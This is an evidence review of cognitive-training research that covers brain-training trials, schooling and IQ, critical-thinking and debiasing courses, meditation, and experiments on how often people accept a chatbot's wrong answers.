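*Ten-Year Effects of the ACTIVE Cognitive Training Trial* (Rebok, Ball and colleagues, 2014) reports that after a decade, speed training still improved performance on tests of speed, with an effect size of 0.66, and reasoning training still improved performance on tests of reasoning, with an effect size of 0.23. Memory training no longer had an effect on memory. The lasting effects are remarkable for about ten hours of practice, but the speed test, like the training, required people to identify and locate objects.

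People in all three trained groups also said they had less difficulty with everyday tasks such as shopping and managing money. The memory group reported the largest benefit, an effect size of 0.48, even though its memory was no better than the control group's. When the researchers tested people on everyday tasks, none of the trained groups did better than the control group. The reported benefit may therefore be a placebo effect, since the control group did no training.

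Only 44 per cent of the original participants remained after ten years, mostly because others had died or withdrawn. The losses were similar in all four groups, so they probably don't explain the differences between the groups, but the people who remained were healthier than average.

Supporters also point out that people who had done speed or reasoning training caused fewer driving collisions in the following six years. However, *Evidence for Narrow Transfer after Short-Term Cognitive Training in Older Adults* notes that they were in more collisions that weren't their fault, and that collisions did not fall overall.

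#### From ten years to twenty

An analysis at five years found no difference in dementia risk. The first sign of an effect came at ten years, when *Speed of processing training results in lower risk of dementia* (Edwards, Xu and colleagues, 2017) reported that the speed group's risk was 29 per cent lower than the control group's. There were 59 cases in the speed group and 75 in the control group, and the result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). The memory and reasoning groups had 63 cases each, only four more than the speed group, but the researchers reported no significant benefit for them.

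Edwards and colleagues also found that each additional session of speed training was associated with a 10 per cent lower risk. But people who are ill or starting to lose their memory are more likely to miss sessions, so this may not mean that more training gives more protection. In *Cognitive Training Attenuates Age-Related Decline in Physical Function Across 10 Years*, Sprague, Phillips and Ross (2019) show how much this can matter. Assigning people in ACTIVE to training had no significant effect on their physical abilities. A benefit from speed training appeared only when the researchers analysed people by the training they had actually received.

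*Impact of cognitive training on claims-based diagnosed dementia over 20 years* (Coe, Miller and colleagues, 2026) extended the follow-up with records from Medicare, the American public health insurance program for older people. These records cover people who had left the study, and the doctors who made the diagnoses were not involved in the trial. The analysis included only 2,021 people, mainly because the researchers left out those with private Medicare plans, whose records are incomplete.

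| Group | People | Diagnosed with dementia | Rate compared with control group | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 491 | 49% | 1.00 | – |
| Memory training | 516 | 45% | 0.85 | 0.70–1.02 |
| Reasoning training | 502 | 44% | 0.88 | 0.73–1.07 |
| Speed training | 512 | 44% | 0.87 | 0.72–1.05 |
| Speed training with boosters | 264 | 40% | 0.75 | 0.59–0.95 |
| Speed training without boosters | 201 | 46% | 1.01 | 0.81–1.27 |

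The rates in the table are hazard ratios. A ratio of 0.75 means that in any given period, people in that group received new diagnoses at three-quarters of the control group's rate. The headline figure of 25 per cent comes from this ratio. The difference in the share of people who ever had a diagnosis was smaller, 40 per cent compared with 49 per cent in the control group.

Marilyn Albert, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that "we now have a gold-standard study" showing people can reduce their risk of dementia. But in the Science Media Centre's *Expert reaction to study looking at cognitive training and dementia* (2026), Baptiste Leurent, a statistician at University College London, calls the evidence "questionable" because no training group as a whole differed significantly from the control group. These whole-group comparisons are the ones in which random assignment made the groups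 alike.

#### Is the booster result real?

The significant result comes from dividing each training group into people with and without boosters and comparing all six subgroups with the control group. If training had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one looking significant would be about one in four. The comparisons share a control group, so the true chance is somewhat lower. Coe and colleagues didn't correct for making six comparisons. Their plausible range implies that the probability of a result this strong by chance is about 0.02. Multiplying by six, the simplest and strictest correction, gives about 0.11, which researchers wouldn't normally call significant.

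Leurent also objects that the subgroups aren't comparable with the control group. To be eligible for boosters, people had to complete at least eight training sessions, which probably excluded some in poor health. The control group had no such requirement. In the speed group, 47 people completed fewer than eight sessions, and 55 per cent of them were later diagnosed with dementia.

This objection is correct, but it may not explain much of the difference. If about 9 per cent of the control group would also have dropped out of training, and 55 per cent of those people had developed dementia, removing them would lower the control group's dementia rate from 49 to 48 per cent. The rate in the boosted speed group was 40 per cent. This rough check ignores when people died, but chance seems a bigger concern than the missing dropouts.

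A better test compares people in the speed group who were randomly assigned to boosters with equally eligible people who weren't. The rate of diagnosis was 19 per cent lower among those assigned to boosters, with a plausible range from 34 per cent lower to no difference. This result is suggestive but borderline, and it was the best of three such comparisons. Boosters made no significant difference in the memory or reasoning groups.

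Coe and colleagues also describe the boosted group inconsistently. Their abstract refers to people who completed at least one booster session, while their results refer to people assigned to receive them. The comparison is fair only if it includes everyone assigned, since healthier people would have been more likely to attend.

Coe and colleagues had registered their plan in advance, which is meant to stop researchers from choosing the analysis that gives the best result. But the plan didn't mention boosters. They say they left them out by mistake and that boosters had been central to the trial from the beginning. The second claim is certainly true, since the original researchers randomly assigned people to boosters in the 1990s, and Edwards and colleagues had already predicted that people with more sessions would benefit most. Even so, the analysis in the registered plan found nothing significant,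 and the analysis that made the news wasn't in the plan.

#### Why speed but not memory?

Coe and colleagues suggest that speed training worked because it adjusted to each person's ability and built an automatic skill, whereas the other groups learned deliberate strategies. Henry Mahncke compares the training to learning to ride a bicycle, which takes about ten hours and lasts for decades. He is the chief executive of Posit Science, which sells the exercise in its BrainHQ program. Karlene Ball, one of Coe's co-authors, owns stock in the company and consults for it.

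The bicycle comparison doesn't fit the results very well. People who did the initial speed training, about ten hours, but no booster sessions were as likely to get a dementia diagnosis as people who had no training. If ten hours were enough to create a lasting skill that protects against dementia, they should have benefited too.

It also isn't clear that speed training worked better than the other two kinds. Counting everyone in each group, with or without boosters, the three training groups had almost identical rates of diagnosis, between 12 and 15 per cent below the control group's. With boosters, the ratio was 0.83 for reasoning training and 0.86 for memory training, and the margins of error for both overlap heavily with the one for speed. Perhaps all three kinds of training help a little, or perhaps something they had in common helped. Unlike the control group, everyone who trained met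 regularly in small groups, and some of their discussions were about using what they had learned in daily life.

The ACTIVE researchers have been more cautious at other times. Gross and Rebok, who are also among Coe's co-authors, wrote with Boot in *Novel Findings Two Decades Following Cognitive Training* (2019) that cognitive training "usually fails to demonstrate transfer" to other abilities or everyday life.

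Better evidence should come from a trial called PACT (Preventing Alzheimer's with Cognitive Training), which has enrolled about 7,500 people aged 65 and over. Participants are meant to do 45 sessions over several years, and the first results will probably come in 2028. It is reasonable to think that speed training with boosters might delay dementia, but the evidence doesn't yet establish that it does.

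### Spatial training and maths in 17,000 children

The largest of these studies tested whether cognitive training helps children learn maths. In 2021 Klingberg and his colleague Nicholas Judd reported results from more than 17,000 Swedish children aged six to eight. According to Karolinska Institutet's *These cognitive exercises help children boost their math skills, study shows* (2021), the children used an app for 20 or 33 minutes a day over seven weeks. They spent about half the time on number lines, finding the right place for a number on a line.

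All the children did the same exercises for the first week. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of five plans for the remaining time, each with a different mix of three activities. In the working-memory exercise, children reproduced a sequence of dots on a grid. In the reasoning exercise, they chose the image that completed a pattern, and in the rotation exercises they turned shapes to fit.

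All the groups got better at maths. Training plans with more reasoning led to the largest improvement, followed by plans with more working memory. Both did significantly better than plans with more rotation. Klingberg told PsyPost, in *A massive psychology study has found that spatial cognition training can enhance children's math learning*, that the researchers measured the improvement with three maths tasks that weren't part of the training.

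This study largely avoids two weaknesses that cast doubt on most positive results for working-memory training, which are differences in expectations and small samples. All the children used the same app and did some kind of cognitive training, so they should have had similar expectations whichever plan they followed. Rotation training in effect served as an active control. With so many children, chance is also an unlikely explanation for the differences.

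The study shows that reasoning and working-memory exercises are better than rotation exercises for learning maths. Because no group did only maths, it doesn't show that they are better than spending the same time on more number-line exercises. It also had no untrained group, so it doesn't show how much the children would have improved in ordinary lessons.

Judd and Klingberg's comparison measures the full benefit of the other exercises only if rotation training does nothing for maths. *Spatial Visualization Supports Students' Math* describes an early experiment in which 40 minutes of rotation training helped six- to eight-year-olds with problems such as 4 + __ = 7. When other researchers tried six weeks of it, the children got better at rotating flat shapes but not at maths. Rotation training therefore probably adds little, so the advantage Judd and Klingberg found is probably close to the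 other exercises' full benefit.

A smaller study from Klingberg's group, *Resting State EEG Related to Mathematical Improvement After Spatial Training in Children* (Zhang, Zaphf and Klingberg, 2021), did include an untrained comparison group. The 57 children who did 25 days of number-line training, combined with either working-memory or rotation exercises, improved more at maths than the 50 who had only their usual teaching. Both trained groups practised number lines, though, so the maths practice could explain the whole difference.

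Karolinska Institutet also reports that some children benefited three times as much from cognitive training as others. This variation might explain why smaller trials disagree. But children learn maths at very different speeds anyway, and without an untrained group it is hard to tell whether a child improved because of the training or would have improved without it.

Judd and Klingberg's study is good evidence that some cognitive exercises help young children with maths while they are learning it. The researchers last tested the children in the seventh week, so they don't know whether the advantage lasted. Klingberg is the unpaid chief scientific officer of the non-profit foundation that owns the app.

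### What follows for adults at work

The participants in these trials were either under nine or over 64 when they trained. The researchers' explanations for the results give reasons to doubt that the benefits extend to people in between, such as a 40-year-old who wants to think better at work.

Berger and colleagues chose young children partly because their brains change more easily, and they cite economic research suggesting that programs for older teenagers and young adults may be less effective. Their explanation for why the gains grow also depends on years of daily lessons. An adult in a settled job has far fewer chances to turn a slightly better working memory into new skills. Apprentices and people retraining as nurses are more like the children in this respect, so they would be the most promising adults to study.

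Adults' gains would also have to last long enough to build on, but in Paradela's analysis of Cogmed trials they had mostly faded within two to six months. By then, the German children were starting to improve at tasks they had not trained on.

ACTIVE offers even less to someone who wants an advantage at work. A later dementia diagnosis would be valuable, but it doesn't show that training helps a healthy 45-year-old think more clearly. Its closest measure of practical judgement was a set of everyday problem-solving tests, and training made no difference to the results after ten years. There is also no sign that speed training works better for people who start younger. The ratio was 0.83 for people who began at 65 to 69 and 0.91 for those aged 80 or over, a difference well within the margin of error.

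Speed training may still be worth trying for someone of 70. It takes about 20 hours, ACTIVE's safety board found no significant harms, and even a modest chance of delaying dementia is worth something. A younger adult who wants to do better at work would probably gain more by spending those hours on the work itself. Klingberg is more optimistic than most about broad benefits, but even he thinks practising the particular skill is likely to be "the most time-effective way" to do better on a test of it.

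## Do schooling, reasoning courses and meditation do better than brain training?

Schooling and short courses in judgement have better evidence behind them than brain training does. Meditation doesn't, because it seems to improve thinking no more than other activities do. A year of school raises IQ scores by one to five points, and some of the gain lasts into old age. Courses of about an hour have made people better at forecasting and less prone to common errors of judgement. But researchers still disagree about whether school makes people more intelligent or just better at many particular skills.

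### How researchers isolate the effect of school

People with more education have higher IQs, but that could be because clever children stay at school for longer. Researchers can't randomly assign children to leave school early, so they look for natural experiments, in which something outside people's control gave some of them more schooling than others.

Changes in the law are one source of these. Between 1955 and 1972 Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, and different areas made the change at different times. Two men of the same age could have had different amounts of school just because of where they grew up, and both took an IQ test when the army called them up at about 19. Suppose that men from the areas that had already changed had half a year more schooling on average and scored 1.5 points higher. Researchers would divide 1.5 by 0.5 and conclude that a full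 year adds three points. With the real data the answer was 3.7, according to Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*

This method is valid only if the reform affected scores solely by keeping people at school. If the same areas hired better teachers at the same time, the estimate would be too high. The estimate also applies only to pupils who would otherwise have left early, and they may gain more or less from a year of school than other pupils.

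Cutoff dates for starting school provide another natural experiment. A child born just before the cutoff starts a year earlier than one born just after. At ten, the two are almost the same age, but one has had an extra year of lessons. To include children with other birthdays, researchers estimate how much scores rise with age within a single grade and subtract that from the difference in scores between grades.

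The weakest approach is to test people in childhood and again as adults, then compare those who had the same childhood score but different amounts of education. This approach doesn't use a natural experiment.

Ritchie and Tucker-Drob combined studies of all three kinds, with more than 600,000 people in total:

| What researchers compared | IQ points per extra year | Average age at the later test |
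|---|---|---|
| Children either side of a school-entry date | 5.2 | 10 |
| People before and after a change in the law | 2.1 | 48 |
| People with equal childhood scores | 1.2 | 63 |

The 5.2-point gain is the least useful figure for predicting what adults will keep, because the children were still at school and nearly half of their tests covered school subjects such as reading and arithmetic. On the other tests, the gain was 3.8 points. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study of this kind that had followed the children into adulthood.

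Studies of changes in the law are better evidence that the gain lasts. In those studies, people tested at 71 had benefited about as much as people tested at 18. In the studies that matched people on childhood scores, the benefit shrank from 2.2 points per year of education at 18 to 0.5 at 83. Publication bias doesn't seem to be a problem here either, because the unpublished studies of changes in the law found larger gains than the published ones.

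#### University adds less

The 1.2 estimate is probably too high, because childhood tests are imperfect. Two ten-year-olds might both score 110, one on a bad day when she would usually score 115, and the other by luck when he would usually score 105. The first child is more likely to go to university, and would probably do better on an adult test even without going. An analysis that treats the two children as equally able will wrongly attribute that advantage to university.

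Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues (2024), in *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*, corrected for this in a study of people born in Britain in 1970. They also corrected for the adult test, a numeracy quiz that was too easy to distinguish the best performers from good ones. They estimate that higher education adds 0.4 IQ points a year, compared with the roughly one point that such studies usually report. A three-year degree would then add about 1.2 points.

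Education has a larger effect on reading and working with numbers than on IQ. In *Schooling and adult cognitive skills*, Cappellari, Checchi and Ovidi (2026) used reforms in 21 European countries and found that an extra year of schooling raised adults' literacy and numeracy by 0.2 to 0.25 standard deviations. Completing college brought larger gains than an average extra year. Schools teach these skills directly, so the larger effect isn't surprising.

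Cappellari and colleagues think work explains part of the result, because people with more schooling get jobs in which they read, calculate and learn more, and this keeps their skills up. The extra schooling increased people's use of these skills at work more than at home, which fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. If the explanation is right, people who hand the demanding parts of their jobs to AI might lose some of what school gave them. The survey ran from 2011 to 2014, too early to show whether this is happening.

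### Does school make people more intelligent?

If school raises general intelligence, pupils should improve at everything intelligence tests measure, including things nobody teaches. If it builds particular skills, they should improve at some things more than others.

Research on schooling provides some of the best evidence for Klingberg's expectation that mental challenge builds capacity. In *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022) analysed data on 6,567 American children aged nine to 11, separating the effect of time at school from the effect of age. A year of school added 0.22 standard deviations to crystallized intelligence, which depends on learned knowledge such as vocabulary, and 0.14 each to fluid intelligence and working memory, or about two IQ points each. A year of school raised working memory twice as much as growing a year older did, although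 the researchers measured working memory with only one task.

In Sweden, extra schooling improved older students' knowledge but not their reasoning. Carlsson, Dahl and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Schooling on Cognitive Skills*, studied young men who took tests before military service on nearly random dates, so some had spent more days at school than others. Ten extra school days raised scores on synonyms and technical comprehension by about 1 per cent of a standard deviation. Over a school year of 180 days, that would add up to 0.18 standard deviations, close to the figure for American children. But the extra days did not raise scores on the logic and spatial tests. Perhaps school develops reasoning more in ten-year-olds than in young men about to finish.

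Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, used data on 1,091 Scots who had taken an intelligence test at 11, in 1947, and took ten different tests at about 70. They compared statistical models of how education might have affected the later scores. In one, education raised general intelligence, which in turn raised every score. The data better fitted another model, in which education affected individual tests without changing general intelligence.

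Education was most strongly linked to remembering stories. It had no significant direct link with repeating digits backwards, putting mixed letters and numbers in order, or repeating a sequence of taps on blocks. These three tests measure working memory, which Judd and colleagues found school improved in children. Any early gain might have faded in the six decades after these people left school.

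The Scottish result is less decisive than it looks because all the models fitted the data quite well, and the researchers had only one childhood test to compare with the ten later ones. Most of these people had also had about 11 years of education, so their schooling varied little.

Other evidence shows that school also improves abilities it doesn't teach. In Ritchie and Tucker-Drob's analysis, laws that lengthened schooling raised scores on tests of fluid intelligence by 2.3 points for each added year. *Education Is Positively and Causally Linked With Spatial Navigation Ability*, which also uses changes in the school-leaving age, reports that schooling improves navigation, which few schools teach.

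These broad gains don't show that school raises general intelligence. Judd and colleagues found that a combined score for general intelligence rose by 0.14 standard deviations, but they calculated it from the same tests, so it would also have risen if children had only got better at several separate things. That explanation seems more likely, given the Swedish and Scottish results. School may have broad effects because pupils practise many different skills for hundreds of hours a year, whereas n-back would have to produce such effects from a single exercise.

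Britain raised its school-leaving age from 15 to 16 in 1972. *No effect of additional education on long-term brain structure* (Judd and Kievit, 2025) compared brain scans of people born just before and just after the cutoff date for the change, and found no difference in brain volume, surface area or connections decades later. People who had chosen to stay in education longer did have brains with a larger surface area, so a researcher without the natural experiment might have concluded that school makes brains grow. However, only about 10 per cent of the people in the sample would have left at 15 under the old law, so the study could have missed a small effect.

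These findings are encouraging in principle but hard for adults to use. Two IQ points is a small gain for a year of full-time school if IQ is the goal, and adults can't repeat their childhood schooling. The evidence that education in adulthood helps is weaker, and the estimated gains are smaller.

### Courses in critical thinking

Courses in critical thinking are a more practical option for adults because they can last a few weeks or even a few hours. They teach people to examine claims, weigh evidence and spot bad arguments. In the largest analysis, Abrami and colleagues (2015) found an average effect size of 0.30 on general tests of critical thinking. *Critical Thinking as an Instructional Goal* (2023), a German summary for teachers by Clearing House Unterricht, gives the detailed results.

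An effect of 0.30 is several times larger than the effect of working-memory training on reasoning in trials with active controls. Randomised experiments also averaged 0.30, so the result doesn't depend on weak studies. But the comparison favours the courses, because a critical-thinking test is much closer to what they teach than an intelligence test is to n-back training.

Longer courses didn't have larger effects. Courses lasting two days or less had an average effect of 0.66, compared with 0.23 for those lasting more than a semester. The differences weren't statistically significant, and only 13 results came from the shortest courses, so the shortest courses probably aren't better than the longest. They may have shown larger effects because students took the test while the lesson was fresh.

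The way teachers taught did matter. Discussion alone had an effect of 0.23 and work on realistic problems 0.25, while courses that combined the two with mentoring averaged 0.57. That last figure is promising but comes from only 19 results. Adults and graduate students gained 0.21 on average, slightly less than schoolchildren, but again the difference could be due to chance.

#### Do the gains last?

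Huber and Kuncel analysed 71 research reports and estimated that a four-year American college degree moves an average student from the 50th percentile in critical thinking to the 72nd, according to the American Educational Research Association's summary, *Does College Teach Critical Thinking?* (2015). That is an effect size of about 0.6.

Some of that gain might have happened anyway. Slate Star Codex's *College And Critical Thinking* (2015) points out that most studies on this subject test students when they arrive at college and again when they leave, with no comparison group of people who didn't go. People may think more clearly at 22 than at 18 whether or not they go to college. The post also jokes that critical thinking is whatever the Watson-Glaser test measures, which is a fair criticism of much of this research.

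For anyone considering a course, Huber and Kuncel's more important finding is that colleges that added special teaching in critical thinking didn't produce larger gains in the long run. Nursing programs are required to develop critical thinking, yet nursing students improved no more than others. Ageing can't explain the lack of a difference, because both groups got four years older.

Abrami's 0.30 and Huber and Kuncel's finding of no long-run benefit could both be right. A course may give students a head start that others make up over the next few years, or the gains may fade once it ends. Either way, the benefits of these courses, like those of many brain-training programs, don't seem to last. The OECD's *Does Higher Education Teach Students to Think Critically?*, which draws on tests in six countries between 2016 and 2021, calls a degree "a poor indicator" of skills such as critical thinking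 and literacy.

### Does critical thinking depend on knowledge?

Oakley and colleagues would say that these courses should first have people memorise the basics of a subject. They argue that critical thinking relies on schemata, mental frameworks that link remembered facts and create expectations. In their view, knowing where to find a fact is no substitute for remembering it. For example, a student who remembers that a chatbot can explain photosynthesis has not recalled anything about how plants use sunlight.

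Wigger argues in *Neuroscience-Informed Theory and Strategies for AI-Enhanced Classrooms* that outside sources are useful only to people who already know a good deal. The paper cites a study, described by Miller and Gildea in 1987, in which children looked up unfamiliar words and used them in sentences. The children often wrote nonsense because they didn't know enough about language to tell which part of a definition mattered. For example, a child who reads that "erode" means "eat out" may write that the family erodes a lot. Someone reading a chatbot's explanation of a medical test could make the same kind of mistake.

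Abrami's results give Oakley some support. The average effect on tests of critical thinking within a particular subject was 0.57, almost twice the effect on general tests. Memory training shows a similar gap between near and far transfer. But the two figures come from different sets of studies and tests, and the subject-specific tests may have been closer to what the teacher had covered.

The same analysis is evidence against the stronger claim that critical thinking depends entirely on knowledge of a subject. Courses that taught general principles without a subject had an effect of 0.26, and courses that taught them explicitly through a subject had an effect of 0.29. Courses that mixed approaches averaged 0.38. Clearing House Unterricht reports no significant difference among the types.

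People seem able to learn some habits of thought that work across subjects, though these habits work better where people know the facts. Someone with good habits and no medical knowledge can ask a chatbot for its evidence and notice when the answer contradicts itself, but is unlikely to notice that it has left out the most probable diagnosis.

None of this tests whether the facts have to be in memory. The students who did better on tests in their own subject might have done just as well with a page of notes. To test Oakley's claim, researchers could teach two groups the same material and have only one group memorise it. Both groups would then look for errors in an AI's answers, with the group that hadn't memorised the material allowed to look things up. If the memorisers caught more errors, especially ones the others never thought to check, her argument would be much stronger.

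### An hour of training in judgement

Better test scores don't guarantee better decisions. Cappellari and colleagues mention a 2019 study by Banks and colleagues that found education had no effect on the quality of people's decisions. Some researchers have therefore tried to train judgement directly.

One of the best tests came from forecasting tournaments that an American intelligence research agency ran between 2011 and 2015. Thousands of volunteers estimated the probability of events such as elections, wars and changes in oil prices. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, randomly assigned some of its forecasters to a training module of less than an hour. The module taught them to start from how often similar events had happened before, to average several estimates, and to watch for common biases.

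Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, reported that the trained forecasters were 6 to 11 per cent more accurate than the untrained ones in each of the four years. This evidence is unusually good because the researchers assigned people at random, repeated the experiment, and scored forecasts against real events whose outcomes nobody could have taught in advance. The benefit also lasted through months of forecasting.

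The improvement is smaller than it sounds because the tournament measured accuracy with the Brier score, which squares the gap between a forecast and what happened. If someone gives an event a 70 per cent chance and it happens, the gap is 0.3 and the score is 0.09. Cutting that score by 10 per cent gives 0.081, the score for a forecast of about 71.5 per cent. A gain like this would rarely change a single decision, but it could be valuable to someone who makes hundreds of them. Part of the error in any forecast is bad luck, which no training can remove.

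#### Games that reduce bias

In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) tested computer games and videos that teach people about biases such as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Players made judgements during the games, found out which biases they had shown, and then practised avoiding them.

A single session with a game reduced bias by at least 32 per cent immediately and by at least 24 per cent two or three months later. The videos reduced it less, by about 19 per cent at both times. People also improved on kinds of problem that the training hadn't covered. But they answered the bias questionnaires as part of a study of bias, so they may have been more alert to bias than they would be at work.

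Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) dealt with this objection in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*. They gave the game to 290 graduate students, who also had to solve a business case in one of their courses. The students had to decide whether a racing team should compete despite a history of engine failures, a problem modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. They didn't know that the case was connected to the training. Students who had already played the game were 29 per cent less likely than those who hadn't yet played it to choose the worse option, which was also the one that confirmed the initial theory.

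That is closer to far transfer than almost anything in the research on n-back. Students applied a lesson from a game to a decision in another setting, without being reminded of it. But the study tested only one decision, made in a classroom by students who had trained recently. Students were also scheduled, not randomly assigned, to train before or after the case, so those who trained early may have differed in other ways.

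These courses probably help people outside the course because they teach a procedure that applies to many problems, such as looking for evidence against their first idea. Von Bastian and her colleagues would call this a gain in efficiency. It doesn't improve memory or intelligence, but people may not need more of either if they know a good question to ask about any claim.

### Meditation

People who recommend meditation usually expect it to improve attention. In mindfulness meditation, a person concentrates on something simple, such as their breathing, notices when their mind has wandered, and brings it back. This is repeated practice at controlling attention, so it is reasonable to expect the skill to carry over to other tasks.

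*The Effect of Mindfulness-based Programs on Cognitive Function in Adults* (Whitfield, Barnhofer and colleagues, 2022) combined 45 randomised studies totalling 2,238 people. The average effect size was 0.15 across all cognitive tests and 0.23 for working memory. Attention, the ability that the exercises most obviously train, did not improve significantly.

People who meditated did better than people who did nothing, but not better than people who did some other activity, so expectation and effort could account for the gains, as with the early n-back results. Most of the studies were also unclear about how well they had guarded against bias. A small real benefit is possible, but nobody has shown it convincingly.

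BaKosh recommends meditation for classrooms as a way to notice when AI is wrong, but it has less support for that purpose than an hour spent learning to look for contrary evidence. People may have other good reasons to meditate, such as coping with stress.

### The four compared

| | Best evidence | Size of effect | How long it lasts | How far it spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schooling | Natural experiments | 1 to 5 IQ points a year; perhaps 0.4 at university | Partly into old age | Many abilities, but perhaps not general intelligence |
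| Critical-thinking courses | Randomised experiments | 0.30 on general tests; 0.57 within a subject | No extra long-run gain in college | Some general benefit, probably more within the subject |
| Forecasting and debiasing | Randomised experiments | Forecasts 6 to 11% more accurate; bias at least 24% lower after two or three months | Months | New forecasts, new kinds of problem and one business case |
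| Meditation | Randomised experiments | 0.15 overall; no clear advantage over active controls | Not established | Working memory, but not attention |

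## Are stronger thinkers less likely to accept wrong answers from AI?

People with higher fluid intelligence, and people who enjoy hard thinking, are less likely to accept wrong answers from a chatbot. That doesn't mean mental training would protect other people. Trust in AI matters more than either trait. People also become noticeably more careful within minutes if someone pays them for right answers and tells them when they are wrong.

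### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term cognitive surrender for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little or no checking. This differs from offloading a task, where the person still judges the result. To find out how often people surrender, Shaw and Nave ran three preregistered experiments with a rigged chatbot and 1,372 participants in total.

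They used reworded questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the obvious answer is wrong. In a similar problem, a coffee and a biscuit cost £4.60 together, and the coffee costs £4 more than the biscuit. How much is the biscuit? The obvious answer is 60p, but then the coffee would cost £4.60 and the two together £5.20. The biscuit costs 30p and the coffee £4.30.

People in the AI group could consult ChatGPT on the same screen as often as they liked, or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some randomly chosen problems and the intuitive but wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation. On the biscuit problem, the explanation for the wrong answer might be that £4.60 minus £4 leaves 60p.

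In the first experiment, 359 people each attempted seven problems in a laboratory. Those without AI got 45.8 per cent right. Those with AI got 71.0 per cent right when the chatbot was set to be correct, a gain of 25 points, and 31.5 per cent when it was set to be wrong, a loss of 14 points (15 in Shaw and Nave's abstract). These averages cover all the problems, though people with AI asked it for help on only a little over half. When they did ask, they followed 93 per cent of the right answers and 80 per cent of the wrong ones.

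People with the chatbot were also more confident, rating their confidence at 77 per cent on average, compared with 65 per cent for people without it. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident. In the third experiment, people rated each answer separately and were about as sure when the chatbot had been wrong as when it had been right. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a related effect, even when the advice was wrong and people had a financial reason to be accurate.

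The chatbot did less damage overall than the 80 per cent figure suggests. Averaged across the problems it got right and those it got wrong, people with AI answered about 51 per cent correctly, slightly more than people without it. The problems were so hard that an assistant that was wrong half the time was still a little better than most people's own reasoning. But using AI raised people's confidence by 12 points and their accuracy by only about five.

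### Time pressure, money and feedback

The second experiment gave some people only 30 seconds for each problem. The third paid some people 20 cents for each right answer, plus an entry in a $20 lottery, and told them immediately whether they had been right. Everyone in these two experiments had the chatbot for all but one problem, which served as the unaided comparison. The last two columns of the table cover people who used the chatbot at least twice:

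| Condition | Right without chatbot | Right when chatbot was correct | Right when chatbot was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 47% | 80% | 20% |
| 30 seconds per problem | 33% | 71% | 12% |
| No payment or feedback | 42% | 77% | 27% |
| Payment and feedback | 64% | 85% | 41% |

Time pressure made people less accurate with or without AI, partly because running out of time counted as a wrong answer. But people under time pressure whose chatbot was correct did much better than people with unlimited time and no chatbot. People on a deadline therefore have good reason to ask a chatbot, but little time to check its answer.

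Payment and feedback more than doubled the share of the chatbot's wrong answers that people rejected after consulting it, from 20 to 42 per cent. People also accepted slightly more of its right answers, 92 per cent compared with 88, so they had become more selective and not just more suspicious. They still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

Shaw and Nave introduced the money and the feedback together, so their experiment can't show which mattered. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested feedback separately. People answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. The assistant always argued for the right answer with some people and for a wrong answer with others.

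When people found out the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable assistant persuaded them 67 per cent of the time and the unreliable one 21 per cent. Without feedback, the figures were 38 per cent for the reliable assistant and 48 per cent for the unreliable one. People couldn't tell from the conversations alone that an assistant was always wrong. This is a problem outside the laboratory, where someone who asks a chatbot about a contract or a rash may not learn for months, if ever, whether the answer was right.

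### Who surrendered less?

Shaw and Nave gave everyone a two-minute test of fluid intelligence and short questionnaires about their trust in AI and their need for cognition, the tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking. Across the three experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they accepted its answer 73 per cent of the time. They rejected it and found the right answer 20 per cent of the time, and rejected it but still got the problem wrong 7 per cent of the time.

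Leaving out that last group, people surrendered in about 79 of every 100 cases. The table shows how the odds of surrendering changed for someone who scored one standard deviation higher on each measure, with a rough conversion into cases:

| One standard deviation more | Odds of surrendering | Cases per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | 63% lower | 58 |
| Need for cognition | 54% lower | 63 |
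| Trust in AI | 4.4 times as high | 94 |

These differences are large but less consistent than the pooled figures suggest. In the first experiment, people with a higher need for cognition consulted the chatbot less often, but once they did, they weren't reliably less likely to follow it. In the second, neither fluid intelligence nor need for cognition predicted whether people followed the chatbot's advice. The second result is easier to reconcile with the others because it counted right advice as well as wrong. Someone who accepts more right answers and fewer wrong ones may follow as much advice overall as everyone else.

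Jones and colleagues also found that people with a high need for cognition resisted the AI assistants most. But the assistants sometimes argued for the truth, and resisting them in those cases would have been a mistake.

### Why the correlation doesn't show that training would help

Working-memory training has little or no effect on fluid intelligence. The most favourable recent estimate for n-back training is 0.12 standard deviations. If that is a real gain in intelligence, and intelligence directly protects people from surrendering to wrong answers, the figures in the table imply that weeks of practice would reduce surrender from about 79 cases in 100 to about 77.

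Even that small benefit might not appear, just as Li and colleagues' n-back training didn't improve students' algebra. People with high fluid intelligence may reject the chatbot's wrong answer because they can solve the biscuit problem themselves, and training that improves only someone's score on pattern puzzles wouldn't help them solve it.

Checking an answer may also be a habit that has little to do with ability. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, people who used the chatbot at least twice had almost the same average score on the intelligence test as those who used it once or never (6.12 compared with 6.16). But the frequent users trusted AI considerably more and enjoyed effortful thinking somewhat less. In the first experiment, measures of personality and ability were only weakly correlated, so plenty of intelligent people presumably don't like to check.

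When people were paid 20 cents a question and given feedback, they rejected twice as many wrong answers. The incentives are very unlikely to have made them more intelligent, so many of them must have already been able to spot the mistakes but hadn't bothered to check. Useful training for those people would change when they check, but Shaw and Nave didn't test whether any course does that. People who can't solve the problem even when they try need something else, such as more knowledge of the subject or a second source.

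### When it makes sense to defer

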